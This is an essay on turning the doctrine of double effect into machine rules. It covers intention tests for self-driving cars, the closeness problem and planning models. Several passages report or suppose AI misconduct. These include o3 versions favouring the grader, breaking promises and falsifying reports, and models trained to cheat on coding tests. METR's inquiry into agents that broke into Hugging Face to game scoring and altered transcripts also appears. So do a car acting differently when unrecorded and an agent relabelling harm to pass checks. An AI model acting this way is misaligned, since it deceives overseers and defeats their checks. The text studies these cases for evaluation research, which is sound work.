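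## Two cars that hit the same dog

The stories about the two bombers state what each pilot wants, but with a machine, someone has to find this out. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* describes two self-driving systems, d₁ and d₂, in the same situation, with the same utility function and the same available actions. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. But d₂ has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can in normal driving. According to the paper, only d₁'s action complies with the doctrine.

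The road, the steering and the injuries are the same for both cars. The causes are the same too, since in each case one turn of the wheel both spares the person and kills the dog.

The two cars differ only on F3b, which forbids intending a bad effect and which d₂ fails. The paper does not name this condition as the difference. F1 and F2 hold for both cars because steering toward the dog is not forbidden in itself, and it kills a dog but saves a person. F3a also holds if we assume that d₂ wants to spare the person as well as kill the dog. F4 holds for both because the same turn would still spare the person if we deleted the dog from the theory, so the dog's death is a side effect. In the trolley simulations, F4 separated the cases and F3b made no difference.

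This works only if the shared utility function measures moral value, not each car's preferences. F3b covers only effects with negative utility. If the function measured d₂'s preferences, the dog's death would have positive utility because d₂ prefers it, so F3b would not apply and d₂ would pass.

### Black boxes and gray boxes

A black box turns sensor data into actions, and nobody can see what happens in between. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* holds that such a system is impossible to verify, because the doctrine depends on intentions. The system could be made to report its intentions, but someone would have to trust that the reports were true. A white box, at the other extreme, has intentions, beliefs and knowledge that can be inspected at any time, so it can be verified, at least in theory.

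The paper sets a minimum between these extremes, the "gray box" requirement. At any time *t*, an inspector must be able to establish two things about a system *a*:

1. Whether it intends a given fact φ to be true, written **I**(a, t, φ) or ¬**I**(a, t, φ).
2. Whether φ is free of any prohibition in the situation σ, written ¬**O**(a, t, σ, ¬φ). Here **O** stands for an obligation, so the formula means that *a* has no obligation to avoid φ.

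A STRIPS-style planner nearly meets this requirement because its designer gives it an explicit goal, and it fully meets the requirement if it also has a ranking of which actions are forbidden. The requirement is harder to meet for systems that only maximize a reward. One common type, the partially observable Markov decision process, chooses actions based on incomplete information, and its basic form treats each state of the world as a single undivided item. The paper suggests splitting states into separate variables, so that an inspector can tell good effects from bad ones, and adding goal states for the system to reach while it collects reward.

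Both proposals infer intentions from goals that a designer wrote down. That would expose a car whose designer had told it to kill dogs. But d₂ *learned* to like killing them, so its official goal might be only to reach its destination safely.

According to the paper, an inspector could not work out the intentions from the utilities alone. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. An agent's intentions also depend, at least, on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. This argument leaves open whether utilities and beliefs together would be enough.

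Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a measure that needs only observable behavior. Evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, including foresight and persistence, and average the scores to decide how much oversight it needs. This wouldn't help distinguish the two cars, because it measures how far a system behaves as if it had intentions, not which outcomes it intends. The two cars could plan equally well and get the same score.

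### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) derives intentions from utilities and beliefs together. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed regardless.

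Some actions have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. The full definition therefore allows us to guarantee a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller set would do. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ another policy it could have followed, and Y the set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in a minimal set Y for which:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as it would be under π

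The guarantee can also be limited to particular circumstances, so that agents don't count as intending lucky outcomes. A video app that maximizes viewing time intends a user to keep watching when its choice of video causes them to, but not when the user has fallen asleep with the app on.

To apply this to the cars, suppose that a person's death has a utility of −100 for each car. A dog's death has a utility of −1 for car 1 and +5 for car 2, and nothing else matters to either. Steering toward the dog then gives car 1 a total of −1 and car 2 a total of 5. The alternative is to steer toward the person:

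| What we guarantee if the car steers toward the person | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | −100 |
| The dog dies | −101 | −95 |
| The person survives | 0 | 0 |
| The person survives and the dog dies | −1 | 5 |

For car 1, guaranteeing the person's survival is enough, because 0 is better than −1. Adding the dog's death also gives a total as good as the original, but that set is not minimal, so car 1 intends only to spare the person. For car 2, only both guarantees together match the original 5, so car 2 intends both outcomes and fails F3b.

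Under this definition, an agent can like an outcome without intending it. Suppose steering toward the dog also scrapes the car against a wall, for a penalty of 10. Car 2 now gets −5 for hitting the dog. If the person were guaranteed to survive, steering the other way would give it 0, so guaranteeing the person's survival is enough to make car 2 steer away, and it no longer intends the dog's death. This verdict seems reasonable, since car 2 likes killing dogs as much as before, but not enough to accept the scrape for that alone.

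These numbers represent what drives each car. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, two cars with the same numbers, beliefs and options would have the same intentions, so the definition can't give the original two cars different intentions if the utility function they share is also what drives them. The definition does handle the million-dollar example, because Ward and colleagues prove that agents never intend an outcome they believe they cannot influence. Someone who buys a lottery ticket in order to win does intend to win, however small the chance.

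The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. On the footbridge, the agent would not need to push the man if the trolley were going to hit him anyway, so the agent intends the collision. The simulated version of F3b did not capture this intention.

What an agent intends depends on its own model of what causes what. Ward and colleagues discuss the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't know who the pedestrian was, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running him over. If car 2's camera mistook the dog for a plastic bag, car 2 would not intend to kill a dog either. An inspector who assumed that the car had identified the dog correctly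 would reach the wrong verdict.

### Changing the circumstances

We can't inspect the utilities and beliefs of a black box, so Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviorally. We fix some outcomes in the real environment and observe whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and fixing fewer of them would not have changed its policy, the agent intended those outcomes. Bratman's tests for the bombers work similarly.

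Suppose the person steps off the road in time. Car 1 now steers away from the dog, because 0 is better than −1, but car 2 still hits it. Next, suppose the person is safe and another vehicle is certain to kill the dog. Car 2 then gets 5 whichever way it steers, so it no longer has a reason to aim at the dog.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version matches the one based on utilities and beliefs under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy after every possible intervention, and it must follow its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption matters in the last example because, if car 2 breaks ties by hitting the dog, its behavior doesn't change and the test fails to detect its intention.

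Researchers have changed the circumstances of real learning systems to distinguish between their possible goals. CoinRun is a video game in which the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels learned to run to the right, which it would do whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin, though they add that checking every set of outcomes is infeasible. Strictly, the experiment shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. Agents trained with coins in many places did go after the coin.

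The method can fail when the intervention changes more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. GPT-4 complied, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive, since guaranteeing that outcome changed its behavior.

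Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have known all along, and so may have had the intention, but the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The test can't distinguish a change in the model's beliefs from a change in its priorities.

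### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same kind of problem as someone inspecting the two cars. An automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. One model may do what its developers intend, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

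Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second disposition *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing what a model believes. They train the model further on invented articles, memos and other documents written as though the new belief were true, because a model may suspect a test if the belief appears only in the prompt. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behavior.

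A single new belief would leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and starts using it, the model may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies with opposite beliefs. One learns that the grader prefers a style *f* and the developers prefer its opposite, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is:

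rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the developers prefer *f*

A positive gap means the grader has more influence on the model than the developers do, a negative gap means the developers have more, and a gap of zero means neither has more.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, developers or a fictional European regulation. The gaps changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

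The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the job. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the model learned | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |

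Both versions broke the promise less often in the second condition, the late version by a much wider margin, whereas a model that followed its developers would have broken it more often. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before the extra training, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

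To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known dispositions. They trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right target for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one of these, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

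This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected these models' behavior. The evidence that this sensitivity grows during training is narrower, because it comes from a single training run. The measurements also come from retrained copies, and the retraining may have changed more than the beliefs.

### Inferring a motive from a real attack

Investigators usually can't rerun a real event with the participants' beliefs changed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Each agent was supposed to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents might have attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, or to learn how the scoring worked so they could manipulate it.

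METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the second motive seemed to be the main one. Within hours of starting to share information, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and many were confident that their own task was impossible to solve in the intended way, so a stolen flag would have been of little use to them.

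Part of what Ward and colleagues' test requires had thus already happened. The agents attacked even though they already had the flags, so getting the flags was not a sufficient reason for the attack. What they wanted instead is less certain, because METR had no comparable group of agents who already knew how the scoring worked. To judge what the agents wanted, METR relied on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Some agents had altered parts of their transcripts in small tests, though METR found that they did not seem interested in altering the reasoning.

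The case also shows why an agent's own model of the world matters. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, and submitting the flags they had generated would have worked. An investigator who knew only how the scoring really worked would have found no reason for the agents to look for a way around that check.

### Goals that no available test can separate

Some differences between goals don't affect intentions. If we multiply all of car 2's utilities by ten, it makes the same choices and intends the same outcomes. More generally, Ward and colleagues' theorem implies that two agents have the same intentions if they meet the theorem's assumptions and would act alike after every possible intervention. The difficulty is that some interventions are possible in principle but nobody can carry them out.

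Suppose a third car likes killing dogs only when it believes nothing is recording it. Its testers record everything, so in every test it drives like car 1. One night, on an unrecorded road, it has to hit a person or a dog and hits the dog. Car 1 would have done the same, but only the third car intends the dog's death. The doctrine gives the two cars opposite verdicts, but testers can't tell them apart from the test results.

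The testers could try to make the car believe that nothing is recording it, much as Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader. But the researchers warn that more capable models may notice an implanted belief and suppress the behavior it would reveal. They also had to adjust their method extensively to get reliable results, so if testers found no reward-seeking in an unfamiliar model, the method might just have failed.

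A successful test can still be consistent with several goals. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval only to avoid being modified. Both models intend to get approval, the first as an end and the second as a means, but the second has no reason to seek it once the grader can no longer affect the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

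Looking inside a model may narrow the possibilities. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 has internal representations related to graders, and that suppressing them changes the model's behavior. This is a step toward a gray box. It shows that the model takes graders into account, but not its ultimate goal in doing so.

Someone who agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that intention is irrelevant to permissibility can permit both cars to hit the dog without knowing which car is which. They would still have a reason to find out before letting the third car back on the road, because it may next meet a dog on an empty street.

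## Is the man's death the means, or only his body on the track?

An inspector who could read a machine's intentions directly would still have to decide how to describe them. On the footbridge, the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley, but the trolley would stop even if he survived the collision. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent intends the collision, not the death, because if the man were certain to die some other way, the agent would still have to push him to save the five. If his death is only a foreseen result of the collision, the doctrine seems to permit the push after all.

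Philosophers call this the closeness problem. According to Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, what first looks like an intended harm can turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen harm.

### The trapped explorer and the terror bomber

The problem came up in a dispute about childbirth. Catholic moralists used the doctrine to permit a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's womb, even though the surgeon foresees that the fetus will die. They also used it to forbid a craniotomy, in which the surgeon crushes the child's skull during labor, even if the mother would otherwise die. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death is not strictly a means to saving her, because the surgeon needs to change the shape of the head and the death itself does not help.

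Foot answered that this reading would make nonsense of the doctrine. In her example, a fat man leads a party of explorers out of a cave and gets stuck in its mouth while floodwater rises behind him. The others can blast him out with dynamite or drown. If Hart's reading were right, they could say that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Foot thought supporters of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse, because the explosion and the death are much too close to treat separately. But she also thought they would have trouble saying how close two events must be before they can't be treated separately.

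In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett gives the terror bomber a similar excuse. The bomber wants the enemy to believe that many civilians are dead, and the belief has to last only until the war ends. He needs only for their bodies to be "inoperative" until then. If the civilians came back to life afterward, his plan would have worked just as well. Similarly, an arsonist needs a building to be in ashes only until the insurance company pays.

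Bennett considers these conclusions absurd, but argues that they follow from the only account of intention he can make sense of. On this account, if a result has two parts and the agent would have acted the same way without one of them, the agent intends only the other. A special rule that nobody can intend the start of an irreversible change without intending the rest of it might block the excuse, but Bennett offers a counterexample. A politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows that the union will never recover, but cares only about December. He doesn't seem to intend the union's permanent end, yet the special rule would imply that he does.

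Another proposal is that crushing the skull and killing the child are a single act with two descriptions. Bennett accepts that this may be true but denies that it helps. If a man pulls a trigger and accidentally kills his wife, pulling the trigger and killing her are the same act, but he intended only to pull the trigger.

The excuse can also be about what the agent intended to harm, rather than how long the harm lasts. In an example from *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a gunman is instructed to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues in court that he intended to kill a mammal, not a human.

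### Deleting a harmful effect from a plan

The closeness problem affects a formal model's verdicts because whoever builds the model has to decide which results to record as separate facts. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) is a good test case. It judges whole plans, because a step that looks bad in isolation may be necessary for a much better result later.

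Their models contain variables, such as the man's condition, and actions that change them. Other events, such as the trolley's advance, happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. The agent's explicit goals serve as its intentions. The five conditions for double effect are close to those of the causal agency models. Condition 1 now requires that no action in the plan have negative utility, and the two conditions on intentions apply to the goals. Condition 5 adds up the utilities of the facts in the final state. Condition 4 forbids a harmful fact in the final state only if it is a means to a goal, so it no longer forbids harm that is a means only to a benefit the agent did not seek.

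To check condition 4, we delete the harmful fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions and run the plan again. The harm is a means if a goal then fails for at least one choice of those actions.

An example with two lights shows why one deletion may not be enough. Someone switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that an object in the room will be visible. Each action makes the room bright. If we delete "the room is bright" from the effects of only one action, the object stays visible. We have to delete it from both to find that the brightness was a means.

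Deleting the fact everywhere would fail in other cases. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light's final state unchanged, but deleting only one changes it. The test therefore has to try every subset of the actions. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel criticize the planning definition in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* for ignoring such combinations.

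The test also corrects a mistake in the causal agency models, under which a surgeon was permitted to kill a patient for his organs if the patient would be dead by morning anyway. When the case is written as a plan, the surgeon kills him in the evening and then operates, and the operation succeeds only if he is already dead. If we delete the death from the effects of the killing, the operation fails and the five die. The death is therefore a means, even though the patient would have died that night. The test can still give the wrong answer when a backup works through a different fact. If the wreckage of a bridge would have stopped the trolley without the man's body, deleting his presence on the track doesn't change the outcome.

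Trying every subset can take a long time. If 30 actions in a plan produce the same harm, there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, ways to choose which actions to delete the harm from. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove that deciding whether a plan satisfies double effect is *co-NP-complete*. This means that whenever the answer is no, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, such as one set of deletions that makes the goal fail. But nobody knows a method that always finds this evidence quickly. Such a method would also solve a large family of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

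The proof turns a logic puzzle into a plan. Deleting or keeping the harm at each step corresponds to making one statement in the puzzle true or false, and the goal fails only if the choices solve the puzzle. Only condition 4 is hard to check, since a computer can check the other four quickly. The result concerns the worst case, but a plan with one action, such as pushing a man, needs only one deletion.

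### Splitting "dead on the track" into two facts

The published footbridge model has one variable for the man, whose value is either "on the bridge" or "dead on the track". Pushing him changes the value to "dead on the track". When the trolley advances, it kills the five if he is still on the bridge. If we delete the effect "dead on the track" from the push, he stays on the bridge and the five die, so the harm is a means.

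But "dead on the track" combines where the man is with whether he is alive. The table shows what happens if we record these separately, giving his death a utility of −1 and his position a utility of 0.

| | Published model | Split model |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the push | The man is dead on the track | The man is on the track, and the man is dead |
| Harm that we delete | Dead on the track | Dead |
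| The man after the deletion | Alive on the bridge | Alive on the track |
| The five after the deletion | Dead | Alive |
| Condition 4 | Fails | Holds |

The agent, the push, the death and the rescue are the same in both models. A programmer could easily choose the split model without thinking about the doctrine, since a planner often has to track where people are whether or not they are alive.

The split model still forbids the push, but only because of condition 1. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel treat pushing as bad in itself and give it a utility of −1, whereas pulling the lever in their switch model has a utility of 0. If we give the push 0 as well, all five conditions hold. The agent's only goal is the survival of the five, and the final state has a total utility of 5 − 1 = 4. The agent could also drop the man through a trapdoor, so treating every push as bad would not help.

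Condition 4 is even easier to meet in a more realistic model, where the push would only move the man and the trolley would kill him. His death would then be an effect of an event instead of an action in the plan. The published test deletes effects only from actions, so it would have nothing to delete. The switch model already has this feature, so it passes condition 4 without any real test of whether the death was useful. Allowing deletions from events too would fix this. The switch would still pass, but so would the push, because the man's death does nothing to stop the trolley.

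Other formalizations have the same weakness. In a causal agency model, one could write the equations so that the push puts the man's body on the track, and his body both stops the trolley and leads to his death. Forcing the death to be false would then still leave the five alive. The rule of Berreby and colleagues applies only when a single event is both harmful and preventive, so it would not apply if the programmer replaced the crash with two events, an impact that stops the train and an injury that kills the man.

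### Counting the collision as a harm

The simplest repair is to count being struck by a trolley as a harm, whether or not the victim dies. Suppose "the man has been struck" has a utility of −1 and the trolley stops because it struck him. If we delete this fact from the trolley's effects, the trolley runs on and kills the five, so condition 4 forbids the push. The person on the side track is struck too, but deleting that fact leaves the five alive, so condition 4 still permits the switch.

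Bennett considers a similar answer for the bombers. A defender of the doctrine could accept that the terror bomber doesn't intend the civilians' deaths, and say that the evil he intends is the lengthy disintegration of their bodies. Bennett says he would be astonished if any of the moralists he criticizes took this option. But it is less strange than he suggests, since breaking someone's body is a serious harm even if the person somehow recovers.

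But the collision can also be split. Suppose the model records "the man has been struck" and "something heavy has blocked the trolley" as separate effects, and the trolley stops because of the blockage. Deleting the harm then leaves the blockage in place, so the push passes again. Foot imagines her explorers saying that they wanted only to blast the man out of the cave, and a model could likewise record "the exit is clear" separately from what the dynamite does to his body. A longer list of harms therefore stops working once someone describes the useful part of one of them as a separate, neutral effect.

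### FitzPatrick on causing and constituting a harm

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that the terror bomber plans to make the civilians look dead by killing them, so their deaths are an earlier step in his plan rather than a side effect of it. He would be just as satisfied if a miracle left them merely unconscious, which shows only that he doesn't want the deaths for their own sake.

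The bomber could reply that the earlier step is only to hit the civilians hard enough to make them look dead. To block this reply, FitzPatrick distinguishes between causing a harm and *constituting* it. Turning the trolley causes a death farther down the track, whereas the explorer's being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. FitzPatrick argues that an agent who knows this can't intend to blow the explorer to bits without intending to kill him.

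He excludes links that exist only by convention. If a university denies financial aid to any student with an F, a teacher who gives an F can foresee the loss of aid without intending it, because other people made the rule.

In the footbridge case, the crushing of the man's body constitutes his being killed, but his standing on the track does not, since he could stand there unharmed until the trolley came. We could add this to the planning test by requiring that whenever we delete a harm, we also delete whatever constitutes it. Deleting the man's death would then delete the crushing of his body. The model would also have to treat the blocking of the trolley as part of the same collision, so that we couldn't delete the crushing and keep the blocking.

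On this account, the timing of a death matters. FitzPatrick discusses someone who cuts an attacker with a knife in order to distract him and escape, knowing that he will bleed to death the next day. The cut and the death are separate events, so she can intend one without the other. Likewise, if the man pushed from the footbridge died in the hospital a day later, the agent would have intended his injuries but not his death. A strict version of the doctrine would still forbid the push, but a version that weighs the intended harm against the benefit might permit it. It is hard to see why a slower death should make the push more acceptable.

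The verdict can also depend on where the victims are. FitzPatrick holds that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, so a pilot who flattens a district to kill one militant can't call the civilian deaths side effects. The strategic bomber can call the children's deaths side effects, because the children are in a building next to the factory. If their hospital were inside the factory, he apparently could not, even if his reasons and the number of deaths were the same. Yet FitzPatrick also holds that removing a womb does not constitute the death of the fetus inside it, because the removal happens to one thing and the death to another. He could say that destroying an area includes destroying its contents, whereas removing an organ doesn't, but that is a fine distinction for a verdict to depend on.

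FitzPatrick accepts that some cases will be unclear and compares them to dusk, which doesn't stop us from telling day from night. He offers no necessary and sufficient conditions for one thing to constitute another, and doubts that anyone could give useful ones. A programmer would therefore have to list by hand which things constitute which others. This is still better than labeling harms as means, because whether crushing a body constitutes killing someone is not a moral question.

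### Quinn on involving people

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Warren Quinn (1989) avoids the question of whether the agent intends the harm. He argues that deliberately affecting someone for one's own purposes is harder to justify when it will harm them, even if the harm itself does nothing to serve those purposes. Quinn calls this *direct agency*. The footbridge is a clear example because the agent uses the man as an obstacle, and this kills him. Turning the switch is indirect agency because the person on the side track has no part in the plan.

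In a model where the trolley kills the man, we can test for direct agency by deleting his presence on the track. The five then die, so his presence was a means of saving them. He also survives, so his presence led to the harm. Recording his death separately changes neither result.

Quinn adds that the agent must violate the person's rights. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) point out in *Quinn on Double Effect* that the definition would otherwise cover a commander who orders soldiers into battle in a justified war. They argue that it still misclassifies some cases. In one, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers racing in the area will kill Sam on the way, and they do. Sam's absence is useful to Jack but his death is not, so Fischer and colleagues think Jack's intentions resemble the strategic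 bomber's. Quinn's definition nevertheless counts this as direct agency.

In another example from Fischer and colleagues, a bomb is about to destroy some valuable books. We could ask Mary, who doesn't know about the bomb, to carry it away, or we could carry it ourselves and leave it beside her. She dies either way. Asking her to carry it is direct agency and leaving it beside her is indirect, so Quinn has to say the first is harder to justify. Fischer and colleagues see no such difference.

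FitzPatrick describes a bomber who wants to demoralize an enemy government without killing civilians. He plans to bomb a city that its people have secretly left, knowing that the government will see the explosions from a distance and assume the people are dead. At the last minute he learns that they have come back, and he bombs the city anyway. His plan would have worked just as well with the city empty, so their presence does not help him achieve his aim, and the bombing counts as indirect agency under Quinn's definition. FitzPatrick thinks the case belongs with terror bombing, and it does on his own account, because destroying the city constitutes destroying the people in it.

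### The signalman who saves the five

Treating the man's death and his position as separate facts does not change the result of the entity-removal test in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The test deletes every formula that mentions him, which removes both facts, so the push still counts as using him. But the test deletes too much in cases where the injured person also helps.

Suppose a trolley is heading for five people, and a signalman in his cabin could turn it onto an empty track but has not noticed it. The agent presses a button that rings a bell in the cabin. Because of faulty wiring, the button also overheats a metal plate under the signalman's hand and burns him. He hears the bell and turns the trolley. The burn is a side effect, since he would have turned the trolley even if he had not been burned.

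Deleting every formula that mentions the signalman also deletes the one that describes him turning the trolley after the bell rings. The five then die, so under the test his burn counts as a means to saving them, and F4 forbids the agent to call him. The paper's warning about events that share an object also applies here, because the injury and the rescue share a person.

Deleting only the burn gives the right answer for the signalman. But in the footbridge case, if we delete only the death, the man's body stays on the track and the push passes the test. The programmer therefore has to decide how much else to delete along with a harm, which is the closeness problem again.

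This table shows whether the agent intends or uses the harm under each test. Under all five, the agent neither intends nor uses the harm to the person on the side track.

| Test | Push, with death and position separate | Signalman's burn | City whose people have returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete only the death or injury | No | No | No |
| Also count being struck or bombed as a harm | Yes | No | No |
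| FitzPatrick: include what constitutes the harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quinn: look for harmful involvement | Yes | No | No |
| Remove the whole person | Yes | Yes | No |

Quinn's definition handles the signalman case correctly because the agent uses the fact that the signalman hears the bell, and hearing it is not what burns him. FitzPatrick's account gives the most plausible answers in the table, but it also depends more than the others on links that someone has to supply.

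### Doing without a criterion of closeness

Some philosophers think no account of closeness succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged. The entry cites a 2015 survey in which Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that the proposed solutions fall short. In *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025), Lee compares versions of the objection, combines two into a dilemma, and argues that nobody has solved it.

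Some defenders of the doctrine accept a narrow view of what people intend. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes followers of Aquinas who would say that a person can fire a flamethrower at an attacker at close range and intend only to stop him. This view makes self-defense easy to justify, but it also makes the explorers' excuse about the dynamite hard to reject.

Others reject the excuse and say they need no criterion to do so. *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) argues that critics have exaggerated the problem and that the doctrine works without any account of closeness. *What have I done?* proposes that we rely on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as a given action. Blowing a man to pieces would presumably count as killing him on that understanding, whatever the explorers say they wanted.

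Bennett anticipates this kind of reply. He grants that people who agree about each case can go on talking about what someone intends as a means, but he does not think such agreement is enough to give the idea a place in basic moral thinking. A formal rule has a further difficulty, because a program lacks our understanding unless someone supplies it, and Knobe's experiments suggest that the labels people supply would partly reflect their moral verdicts.

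## A smart home, and how an agent could relabel harm as a side effect

The people who write a model's entries can change its verdict without meaning to. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher describe using Juno, a new implementation of the HERA library, to judge the actions of a smart home that controls the lamps and can try to evacuate the people inside. If a fire broke out at night, the house was supposed to turn on the lamps and get everyone out. Juno's version of double effect forbade this, so the house did not evacuate them.

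### The burning house

With slightly shorter names, the published equations are:

- lamps on := turn on lamps
- people can see := lamps on ∨ daylight
- people leave := attempt evacuation ∧ people can see
- people safe := people leave ∨ ¬danger

The model has no equation for danger, but danger := fire is the obvious one. Lit lamps have a utility of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety has a utility of +10. The model also specifies that the evacuation attempt is intended to make people leave and that turning on the lamps is intended to light them.

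If we force the lamps to be off at night, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lit lamps are therefore a harm that causes a benefit, which condition 4 forbids. Dennis and Fisher admit that they had not fully grasped this condition when they wrote the model. The colleagues who built Juno with them could not agree on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean toward treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lamps being on. The lamps themselves then have a utility of 0, and the model gains one equation, whose result has a utility of −1:

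- electricity used := lamps on

If we force "electricity used" to be false, the lamps stay on and everyone still gets out, so condition 4 holds. The evacuation is otherwise unchanged, with the same lamps lit, the same electricity used, and the same people leaving.

Condition 4 was not the only obstacle, though. This table treats turning on the lamps and evacuating as one combined action:

| Condition | Published model | Repaired model |
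|---|---|---|
| 1. The action is not bad in itself | Holds | Holds |
| 2. No intended result is bad | Fails, because the house intends the lamps to be on | Holds |
| 3. Some intended result is good | Fails | Fails |
| 4. No harm is a means | Fails | Holds |
| 5. The total is above 0 | Holds (10 − 1 = 9) | Holds (10 − 1 = 9) |

Condition 3 fails because the model gives value to people's safety but lists only their leaving, which has a utility of 0, as the house's intention. Read literally, the model would forbid an evacuation even in daylight, regardless of the lamps. The published model is simplified, so the working program may have contained the missing entry. If we add people's safety to the intentions, the model meets all five conditions.

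Two of the published formulas are also stricter than the sentences that explain them. The explanation of condition 2 requires intended results to have a utility of at least 0, but the formula requires more than 0, so the house could not intend people to leave, which has a utility of 0. The formula for condition 4 forbids a harm from causing anything neutral, so the repaired model would fail again if someone added the harmless fact that the electricity meter has moved.

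The repair makes sense if the bad result of using electricity is a higher bill or an emptier battery, which is probably what people mind. That result comes afterward and helps nobody escape. But current has to flow before a lamp lights up, so a programmer could also put the use of electricity before the light and give it the −1. Condition 4 would then forbid the evacuation again. A sensible rule would not let this choice decide whether people are evacuated from a burning house.

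Dennis and Fisher use the story to answer the common claim that rules of this kind need no further checks because the people affected can read and approve the entries. They argue that many people would have approved this model without noticing the problem. A fire drill at night would have revealed it, because the house would have done nothing. A model that permits too much is harder to catch, because the action goes ahead and the documentation looks fine.

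### Three descriptions of the same harm

In these systems, a programmer writes the model. An AI agent that plans its own actions might write some of it, or at least state its own intentions, and would then have the same freedom as Dennis and Fisher.

Suppose an agent manages an apartment building in winter and has to find a home for a family of five. An elderly tenant lives in the only suitable apartment. The agent turns off his heating, he catches pneumonia and moves to a nursing home, and the family moves in. Turning off the heating also saves energy. The equations are:

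- ill := heating off
- vacant := ill
- family housed := vacant
- energy saved := heating off

In this example, the tenant's illness has a utility of −2, housing the family +5 and saving energy +1, for a total of 4. The agent plans to empty the apartment by making the tenant ill, so if it listed its intentions honestly, it would include the illness. Conditions 2 and 4 would both forbid the plan.

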